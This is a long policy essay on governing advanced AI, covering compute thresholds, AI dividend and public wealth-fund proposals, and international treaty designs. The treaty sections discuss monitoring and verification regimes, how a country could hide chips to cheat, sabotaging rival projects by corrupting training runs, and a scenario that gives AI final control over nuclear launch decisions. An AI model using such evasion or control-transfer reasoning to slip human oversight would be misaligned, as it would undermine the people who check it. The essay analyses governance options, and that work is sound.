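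The European Commission can already change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. That is fast enough for a slow takeoff. But the Commission can't keep lowering the threshold for ever to cover the same dangerous ability. If the computing power needed for that ability fell threefold each year, a system that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 1.5 × 10²¹ in eight years. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about six weeks, so the regulator would have to supervise anyone who owned one such chip.

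Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers base shared safety standards on loss instead of computing power. Each developer would promise not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would automatically account for better algorithms, which a FLOP threshold ignores. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and set out the drawbacks. Developers who reached the limit would have a reason to put more effort into RL, which brings its own alignment problems, and could spend the pause finding better training methods. Companies also test their models on different text, so a regulator would need a secret common test to compare them.

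If duties apply to companies, regulators don't have to decide which training runs count. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, but a law could impose similar duties on any AI developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Moving compute from training to RL or to running models wouldn't exempt a developer, because its accounts would show spending on all three.

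Like New York's revenue threshold, the spending rule would miss a small company with a dangerous model, and better algorithms make such companies more likely. Regulators would need capability tests for those models and a low compute threshold above which developers only had to register. If the threshold wrongly included a harmless developer, the only burden would be an unnecessary form.

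## Do AI dividends and public ownership pay out in every scenario?

Some proposals deal with who gets the money advanced AI makes, whereas controls on computing power affect who can build it. Most of these proposals would pay ordinary people a regular sum, and they differ mainly in where the money comes from.

A tax on AI companies' profits raises nothing from a company that makes a loss or reports its profits in another country. A tax on AI use raises money even if nobody makes a profit, but legislators would have to keep adjusting it as prices change. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of the price when a million tokens cost $10, but ten times the price if competition cuts the price to 10 cents.

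A public wealth fund holds shares in companies and pays people from the dividends or by selling some of the shares. How much it can pay depends on which companies it holds and how well they do.

Under a windfall pledge, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed this and included an illustrative schedule. A company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is now around $120 trillion, so the first threshold is about $120 billion. Only a few companies have ever reached it, and a company that signs while such profits look unlikely can expect to pay little.

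A government or company could also give people computing power instead of money. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. Giving each of 340 million Americans an hour a day on an H100 chip would occupy about 14 million H100s round the clock. At a rental price of $2 an hour, each person's share would be worth $730 a year, and less as chips got cheaper.

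### How Alaska's and Norway's rules have lasted

Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 this year.

The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but legislators can spend the earnings by a simple majority. For decades they followed a formula that tied the dividend to those earnings. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the formula didn't oblige Alaska to pay. A 2018 law limits yearly withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value. Legislators have mostly kept to that limit, but they argue every year about how to divide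 the money between dividends and the budget. If all of a 5% withdrawal went to dividends, each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people would get about $6,100, about five times this year's payment.

Norway's oil fund is only allowed to invest abroad. Since 2001, governments have aimed to spend no more than its expected real return, which they put at 4% a year until 2017 and at 3% since then. This guideline has no legal force, and the government exceeded it during the pandemic, but the main parties still accept it. It has lasted better than Alaska's statutory formula, probably because Norway taxes its people heavily and doesn't need the fund to pay for basic services. Alaska has had no state income tax since 1980, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for state money.

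### The proposals of 2026

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in each of the largest American AI companies. According to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its shares within 90 days. The tax would cover data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. New companies would owe it once their sales reached the threshold, and companies with other lines of business would have to separate those from their AI business.

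*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly makes the payment monthly.) But the bill also lets the government spend the payout on "other measures", such as housing or health care, so a future Congress could divert money from the cheques, as Alaska's legislature did.

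President Trump has spoken warmly of a public stake in AI companies but has not published terms. On 5 June he told reporters that the companies could give "pieces" to the public, which "would make them rich", according to the Miami Herald. He said he had discussed this with the major companies, which surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks between OpenAI and the government. Under Altman's idea, every leading AI company would give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

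OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in April, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and other firms that use AI, but the paper leaves open how to finance it. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points to Altman's separate suggestion that large companies pay an annual tax, in shares, of 2.5% of their market value. A fund that kept all those shares would own about two-fifths of each company after 20 years. The April paper also suggests higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps on automated labour, according to Fortune (April 2026).

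In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that governments first measure job losses more closely, then pay to slow them, for example by insuring workers against having to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale, he would add long-term income support, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, in which people would own investments themselves.

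In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a twentyfold increase in value could bring the fund's stake to 19%. Unlike a windfall pledge, this sets shares aside before the company has made large profits. But Anthropic will own the fund outright and hadn't yet said who would oversee it or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

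### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The table compares this payment with a law promising everyone $1,000 a year whatever happens, and with a windfall pledge based on the schedule in *The Windfall Clause*. For the pledge, suppose the fund's companies are five equal firms worth $14 trillion in total, their yearly profits are 4% of their value, and everything they give away goes to Americans.

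| Case | Share fund | Fixed promise | Windfall pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share values stay the same | $1,030 | $1,000 | Nothing |
| Share values fall 70% | $310 | $1,000 | Nothing |
| Share values rise twentyfold | $20,600 | $1,000 | About $3,200 |
| Profits move to firms outside the scheme | Close to nothing | $1,000 | Nothing |

Only the fixed promise pays the same in every row. But it costs $340 billion a year, and in a crash the government would have to find that money while its tax revenue was falling. In the twentyfold case, it would give people very little of the new wealth unless legislators raised the payment.

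The pledge pays nothing today because each of the five companies earns $112 billion, just under the threshold. The payout also depends on details that have little to do with need. If one company earned all the profits in the twentyfold case, it would owe about $5,900 per American, because more of its profit would fall in the 20% band. If world output doubled while profits grew twentyfold, the thresholds would double too, and the five companies together would owe only about $290 per American. Sharing the money with the whole world, as *The Windfall Clause* intended, would make each of these sums about 24 times smaller.

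The fund's payout figures are 5% of the value of its shares, but the bill wouldn't let it sell any shares. Sanders says the money would come from company dividends, but admits that many AI firms aren't profitable yet, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in 2024. If the AI companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, which is closer to normal for large American companies, each person would get about $206. The fund could pay more if it could sell shares, but it would then own less of the companies every year.

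If every company gave only 5%, as Altman suggested, the fund would be worth $700 billion and a 5% payout would come to about $103 per person. Even the full $350 billion payout is only about 3% of what American workers earn, which Prospect puts at almost $12 trillion in 2024. At the same 5% payout rate, a fund would need to be worth $24 trillion to replace a tenth of those earnings.

### Valuation, investment and political control

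The Sanders release says that the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if the companies lose value. The government would have bought nothing, so it couldn't lose its own money. But the public, as owners, would bear half of any fall in value, and people who had come to rely on $1,030 would have to manage on $310.

The tax could also lower the company values behind the $7 trillion estimate. The Center Square reports that analysts predict it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work offshore. It could also deter investment. For example, an investor might put $1 billion into a new company because she expects her stake to be worth $1.6 billion. If she knew the company would have to hand over half its shares, she would expect only $800 million and wouldn't invest. Taxing only existing companies would avoid this, since their investors have already spent their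 money, but the fund would then get no shares in any new company that overtook them. The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but they would do less to stop founders from starting companies abroad.

Sanders wants the shares partly for their votes, which seven commissioners could use to block decisions that would harm the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, warned that government ownership could lead to a "CCP-style social credit system", according to a June report in Fortune (2026). In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who objects that the government can't stay neutral if it owns companies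 that it also buys from, taxes and investigates.

Ownership could make the government too lenient as well as too powerful. A safety law that cut AI share values by 10% would reduce each person's yearly payment by about $103, and the companies would tell voters about the loss. Norway has largely avoided this conflict because its fund owns no Norwegian companies and may hold at most 10% of the voting shares in any other listed company. An American fund could hold non-voting shares, which would give it less power to abuse. But its commissioners then couldn't stop a dangerous project, and the payments would still give voters a reason to oppose regulation.

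DeHaven also argues that Norway and Alaska are poor precedents because their governments already owned or controlled the resources. Another difference is that an oil field can't move to another country.

In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, Stanford supports an AI dividend but objects that all these plans leave the shares with the government. Giving people the shares directly would weaken political control but would carry the same risks as Russia's vouchers.

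### Dividends in the five worlds

The table shows which designs would pay.

| Test world | Public share fund | Tax on profits or use | Windfall pledge | Grant of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Little, once share prices fall | A modest, steady sum | Nothing | A modest benefit |
| Slow and dispersed | Something, if it holds many companies | Use taxes do better than profit taxes, because competition cuts profits | Little, because few companies earn enough | A useful benefit |
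| Slow and concentrated | A great deal, if the dominant company pays dividends | A great deal, if profits stay in the country | A great deal | Whatever the dominant company supplies |
| Fast and dispersed | Unpredictable, since the winners may be new or foreign | Too little at first, because taxes arrive late | Little | Quick help, if the data centres are ready |
| Fast and concentrated | Whatever the dominant actor allows | The same | The same | The same |

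If AI stalls, the main danger is a promise that made sense only if AI boomed. The fixed $1,000 would cost about 5% of the federal budget every year, and Sanders's tax would have discouraged investment for little return. The windfall pledge would do no harm because nobody would owe anything. Altman's yearly share tax would do little, since it would take only 2.5% of a disappointing industry each year. But if a fast takeoff began a year after the law passed, Altman's fund would own only a few percent of the companies when their value soared, while Sanders's fund would already own half.

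Legislators may find any regular payment hard to change. Alaska's governor lost popularity after his veto, and his successor won in 2018 by promising full dividends. The legislature refused to pay for them, so voters' support made the dividend politically harder to cut but didn't guarantee the full amount. In a fast takeoff, legislators might not have time to change a payment, so a law should set it as a percentage of something that moves with the economy, such as national income.

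In the slow and dispersed world, the commission or tax office controls the payments. It could easily lose that control in the slow and concentrated world, where one company provides most of the fund's income and can cut its dividend when commissioners annoy it. A compute grant is worse because the company could switch off one person's account while still supplying everyone else. In the fast and concentrated world, no design can make the dominant actor pay, though it might do so voluntarily.

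### Gains that the fund would miss

AI could make people much better off without making its developers rich. If competition cuts the price of a will from $1,000 to $10, the customer saves $990 and the developer may earn a few cents. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI followed that pattern, a fund that owned half of every AI company would receive about 1% of the gains.

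A small dividend in the dispersed worlds may therefore mean that customers are getting a good deal. But someone who loses a $60,000 job and saves $5,000 a year on services such as legal advice still needs support, and a fund that depends on AI profits can't provide much of it. Broader taxes, such as land or consumption taxes, could raise more, because people will spend some of what they save on other things, including housing.

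American AI companies sell to the whole world, but Sanders's fund would pay only people in the United States, so a Kenyan who lost call-centre work to an American model would get nothing. If the fund's $350 billion were shared among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43.

Some countries can tax AI profits at home. 鲍, in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, reports that a South Korean presidential official proposed a "citizen dividend" from excess AI profits after the value of the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix soared. A country without such companies can buy shares in foreign ones. Anthropic's roughly 300 investors include Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A government that fears the British Transformation Economy scenario, in which AI's profits flow overseas, is better protected by a fund that invests worldwide than by one that backs domestic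 start-ups. Poor countries can't afford to invest much this way, so a windfall pledge with worldwide recipients may be the only available design that pays them anything.

### A government that doesn't need taxpayers

Income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government needs most people to work and earn. In the twentyfold case, Sanders's fund would pay out $7 trillion a year, about as much as the federal government now spends. Officials could fund the government with money from a few companies, so citizens who threatened to strike or withhold taxes would have much less bargaining power.

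Political scientists have studied a similar problem in countries that depend on oil revenue. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and, in 2011, disputed that oil was the cause. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. But oil states still need some workers and soldiers, and a government with very capable AI might need hardly any.

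Some development economists propose that oil states pay their oil revenue to citizens and then tax part of it back. A government could do the same with an AI fund. It would have to persuade voters to accept each tax, and everyone would immediately see any cut in the payment. This arrangement would protect people only while elections still worked.

### When should payments start?

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. But in Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little AI exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). US unemployment was only 4.0% in November (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Pay and benefits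 fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and this could be the first year they are below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). But labour's share was already falling long before modern AI.

Amodei would make long-term support conditional on a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour. That condition would be hard to apply, because nobody can tell at the time whether a fall is permanent. An employment trigger like the one described earlier would avoid that question. Politics may also cause delay. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that OpenAI's ideas would become viable only if AI's disruption were severe enough to rearrange political coalitions. By then, a fund would have to buy its shares at the new prices or take them from much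 stronger companies.

Legislators could deal with this by filling a fund early and starting large payments later. If a $7 trillion fund reinvested 5% a year for ten years at constant share prices, it could then pay each person about $1,680 instead of $1,030. During those ten years it could make a token payment of perhaps $20 a year. In 2020 the US government sent many pandemic payments within weeks, but people whose bank details it lacked had to wait longer for a cheque. A small yearly payment would keep those details up to date, so the government would only have to change the amount when the conditions for larger payments were met.

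## Can a treaty on AI development survive a change in circumstances?

A country can tax its AI companies or restrict its chip exports, but it can't slow AI development worldwide unless its rivals slow down too. Governments often take more than a year to bring a treaty into force. After that, an AI treaty would have to keep working as the technology and the balance of power changed.

General treaty law gives a government little room to leave a treaty because circumstances have changed. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a fundamental change of circumstances can release a country only if the parties didn't foresee the change, had relied on the old circumstances when they agreed, and now face radically different obligations. Hungary used this argument to try to leave a dam project on the Danube, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997. A country that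 had signed a treaty about superintelligence could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen powerful AI. Negotiators therefore have to write any flexibility into the treaty itself.

### How older treaties allow for change

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a fast procedure for changing its rules and a slow one. The parties can use the fast one, called an "adjustment", to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already lists. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The new limit binds every party six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes the slow procedure, an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

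The original Montreal Protocol would only have halved the use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete ban in developed countries from 1996. By contrast, the United States didn't ratify a 2016 amendment on a newer group of chemicals until 2022. The protocol also has an escape clause for essential uses, which let manufacturers keep putting CFCs in asthma inhalers until they had an alternative.

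A compute threshold in an AI treaty could work like the Montreal Protocol's limit on a listed chemical. But chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs, which made each new limit easier to accept, whereas limits on AI will probably become more expensive to obey as AI becomes more valuable. The United States and China are also unlikely to let a majority of other countries set limits on their AI training.

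The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, began with a limited term. Early American and Soviet drafts had no time limit, but Italy and West Germany were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever. As a compromise, the treaty called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would extend it either indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote, and as part of the bargain the nuclear powers promised to complete a test ban treaty by 1996. Countries signed a test ban treaty that year, but it has never come into force, and the NPT members without nuclear weapons can no longer use the treaty's end date as leverage.

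Members can also leave the NPT on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised their supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos used the NPT as her main case in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). In her model, governments don't know in advance how the gains from an agreement will be divided. The more uncertain they are, the more they should want a limited term and a chance to renegotiate. But renegotiating is only worthwhile if they have learned something, so a limited term is less useful when outside events hide the agreement's own effects. She later tested her ideas on a random sample, eventually 234 agreements, from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that uncertainty made limited terms more likely.

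Her model has mixed implications for how long an AI treaty should last. Nobody knows who would gain most from a treaty, which is a reason to keep it short-term. But if AI progress slowed after the treaty came into force, governments might not be able to tell whether the treaty had worked or progress had stalled anyway. Inspections would help them tell which, so a review date is much more useful in a treaty that also produces data.

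### Four designs for AI

| Design | What sets it off | How others verify it | How it changes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Coming into force; its rules depend on training compute | Chip tracking, inspectors and interviews with researchers | A technical body updates thresholds, subject to veto; amendments need consensus | When AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous; members can leave on 12 months' notice |
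| Conditional treaty | A model passes a compute threshold | Audits of models, security and company governance | Rules adapt to new research | No end date; a pause depends on the auditors' findings |
| MacAskill's convention | Experts decide that an intelligence explosion is beginning | Each country must show that it has paused | Delegates can extend the convention | After one month, unless extended |
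| Plan A | The United States and China make a deal, in 2029 in the scenario | Chip tracking, audited data centres and public research | Both countries raise a capability ceiling together | Around 2040, when trusted AI takes over enforcement |

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, which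 would otherwise make the thresholds obsolete.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would take 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore need many small clusters working together, or much better algorithms.

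MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes something close to the Montreal Protocol's two procedures. A technical body can change the thresholds unless a member of the executive council (at first, the United States or China) vetoes the change. In an emergency, the body's director can change key thresholds alone for up to 30 days, after which the changes need the council's approval. Fundamental amendments need consensus, and the members hold a review conference every three years. The weak point is that either country could end an emergency limit after 30 days by refusing to approve it.

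The withdrawal rules are meant to stop a country from leaving the treaty and then building what it bans, as North Korea did with the NPT. *Article XV* of an earlier version copies the NPT's language on extraordinary events but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that time, the departing country must help the others make sure that it won't be able to build dangerous AI. This requirement matters more than the longer notice, because a country that left with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. But if a government has to give up its chips to leave, its commitment is in practice permanent, and it may refuse to sign for that reason.

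*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes allowing development above a compute threshold under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposal depends heavily on the quality of the audits. The paper notes that nobody yet knows how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that the British institute has said its tests can't certify a system as safe.

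Even the starting threshold is disputed. Thresholds in the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. One proposal would have governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while another set of researchers suggests revising thresholds every couple of months. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell ninefold a year, it would fall by about 30% in two months and almost 90% between annual meetings.

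The philosopher William MacAskill would leave most of the rules until later. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, he proposes that the United States commit now to a one-month pause at the start of an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast technological progress driven by AI. Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress. Experts would use technical and economic benchmarks to decide when the explosion had begun. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on subjects from space resources to the rights of digital beings. Ideally, the pause would come before any country was far more powerful than the rest, but late enough for delegates to get useful help from AI.

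MacAskill's list has ten subjects, so delegates would have three days for each if they took them in turn. He expects people to do much of the drafting beforehand, once they know a convention is coming. Delegates finished the UN Charter in two months in 1945 by working from a draft prepared the year before. Ratification would be harder to speed up. The NPT came into force 20 months after the first countries signed it, and an intelligence explosion could be over in that time. Governments could instead apply the new treaties provisionally, as they did with the world's main trade agreement from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

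Plan A is a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI 2040* that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the *AI 2040* website, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

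Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a personal account by a contributor, explains how the two countries could do this without trusting each other. They would use customer records and inspections to trace an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, then move them to data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Both countries would raise the permitted level of AI ability at the same rate until the mid-2030s, pause at the level of top human geniuses, and use those systems to work on alignment. Around 2040 they would give AI they had come to trust the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, so that no human leader could break the deal by force.

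In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that terms attractive to China would be unacceptable to the United States. He points out that Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Even if inspectors could confirm that both sides were obeying a limit, the two countries would still have to agree on who should be ahead when it takes effect.

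### How would a halt end?

Critics of MIRI's agreement say it has no exit plan. They also worry that its research ban would slow the safety work the halt is supposed to allow, since researchers learn a lot from studying more capable models.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. Defenders add that the council can relax the rules when developers produce convincing evidence of safety, and that people then will be better able to judge that evidence than anyone drafting a treaty now. The critics answer that a council that approved stronger models step by step would be following Plan A anyway.

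The defenders are right that nobody could write a useful safety test today for AI that doesn't exist. But the council decides unanimously, so either power could block an end to the halt. If China thought the conditions had been met and the United States disagreed, China could only wait or leave. The agreement could reduce this danger by naming an expert panel and requiring the council to vote within, say, 90 days of the panel's findings and publicly explain any refusal to end the halt.

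Supporters of Plan A want to finish within a decade or two, partly because agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia had suspended its participation. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran less than three years after agreeing to it. An AI treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, 36% of lasting twenty and 8% of lasting fifty.

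Plan A is less likely to collapse before it finishes, but a collapse could do more damage. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal pauses software progress around 2030 while the world keeps building data centres. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2040, an intelligence explosion could have 10,000 times as much compute as one at the start.

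The extra compute protects against secret cheating. If a country hid 1.5% of the world's chips in 2030 and could not add to them, its share would fall to 0.00015% by 2040. But the extra compute doesn't help if a government openly seizes the data centres on its own territory. The two powers could limit this danger by slowing the growth in compute as well, though they would then have less compute for alignment research and economic growth.

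### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a rival approach that needs no treaty, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly corrupting its training runs and eventually by attacking its data centres. Every government would expect this, so none would try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive.

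In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sets out the criticisms of MAIM that he and two RAND colleagues made. They argue that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. They also see no clear threshold for attacking, and intelligence on the other side's progress may be too poor to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence quickly could also prevent the attack. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because both sides would be constantly preparing to strike first.

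False alarms alone could make this very dangerous. If each country had a 1% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other was about to win, the chance of at least one such mistake within ten years would be 91%. Leaders wouldn't act on every mistake, but they would have to decide quickly and with little evidence.

MIRI's agreement and Plan A still include threats of force. MIRI's would allow targeted cyber or military attacks on superintelligence projects as a last resort, and Plan A includes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". A treaty would at least define the violation in advance, give each side inspectors' reports to check before acting, and give leaders milder responses to try first, such as sanctions.

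Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while they improve their intelligence gathering, stay competitive and, as in RAND's Rideout strategy, make their infrastructure more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. His plan therefore suits the slow worlds best. The promise would be hardest to keep in a fast takeoff, because each side would fear that the other was about to win.

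### The four treaties in five worlds

A successful halt would turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. For the fast-takeoff worlds, the table therefore covers what happens if takeoff begins before the treaty is fully working or after it has broken down.

| Test world | MIRI's agreement | Conditional treaty | MacAskill's convention | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Unnecessary, and it blocks useful models | Unnecessary but fairly cheap | Probably never meets | Unnecessary, with expensive inspections |
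| Slow and dispersed | Works if members keep it going for decades | Works well if the audits are good | Helpful but not essential | Works if both powers stay committed |
| Slow and concentrated | Needs the leader's consent | The auditors may depend on the leader | The leader writes the treaties | The leader has little reason to let others catch up |
| Fast and dispersed | Works only if inspections have already begun | The audits fall behind | Useful if takeoff lasts many months | Works only if inspections have already begun |
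| Fast and concentrated | Works only before one actor has won | The same | The same | The same |

MIRI's agreement would do the most harm if AI progress stalled. Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the ban would stop companies from even replacing models that people had used safely for years. MacAskill's convention would impose almost no burden if nobody ever called it. But a reader of his note warned that governments might neglect gradual dangers while they waited for an explosion that never came, or that a benchmark might trigger the convention when there was no explosion. On the positive side, the same reader noted that sceptical governments might agree to large concessions because they never expected to have to make them.

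MacAskill concedes that his plan works best if takeoff happens at medium speed. If AI went far beyond human level in days or weeks, delegates would arrive too late, and if it took decades, ordinary diplomacy would be enough. The plan also requires the leading country to be more than a month ahead. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, so the United States could probably pause without losing its lead, but that gap could shrink before anyone called the convention.

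MIRI's thresholds are the fastest to change, because one official can act alone for 30 days. In a six-month takeoff, the United States and China would still have to agree to keep the new limit before the second month. Plan A also requires both countries to agree before raising its ceiling, but a deadlock there is safer because it leaves the ceiling in place, whereas a deadlock under MIRI's emergency rule removes the new limit.

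In both designs, the United States and China hold the power to change the terms. The account of Plan A describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in exchange for benefits such as access to AI and a share of the wealth. Brazil and Kenya might accept that, but they couldn't stop the two powers from changing the terms later. In MacAskill's convention, the United States would probably make the final decision. The conditional treaty spreads power more widely, among national institutes, although a small country's institute may lack the staff and computers to challenge an American audit.

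### Where diplomacy stands

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The two countries can also build on unofficial contacts, such as the 14 rounds of talks on AI that Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

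None of this limits development. Eight days after Bessent's announcement, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). MIRI suggests reaching its agreement in stages, with a secure channel between senior officials in the second stage, after both countries would have begun tracking their own AI chips and research in the first.

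Multilateral talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. After 13 years, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves the question open (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that the 128 parties couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The forum works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Supporters of a landmine ban faced the same obstacle in the 1990s and wrote their own treaty elsewhere, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

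The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons may be a poor guide to the prospects for a treaty on AI development, because weapons are an unusually hard case. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. An army won't let a rival inspect its drones, and a software update could make a drone autonomous the day after an inspection. A large data centre is easier to inspect because it doesn't move.

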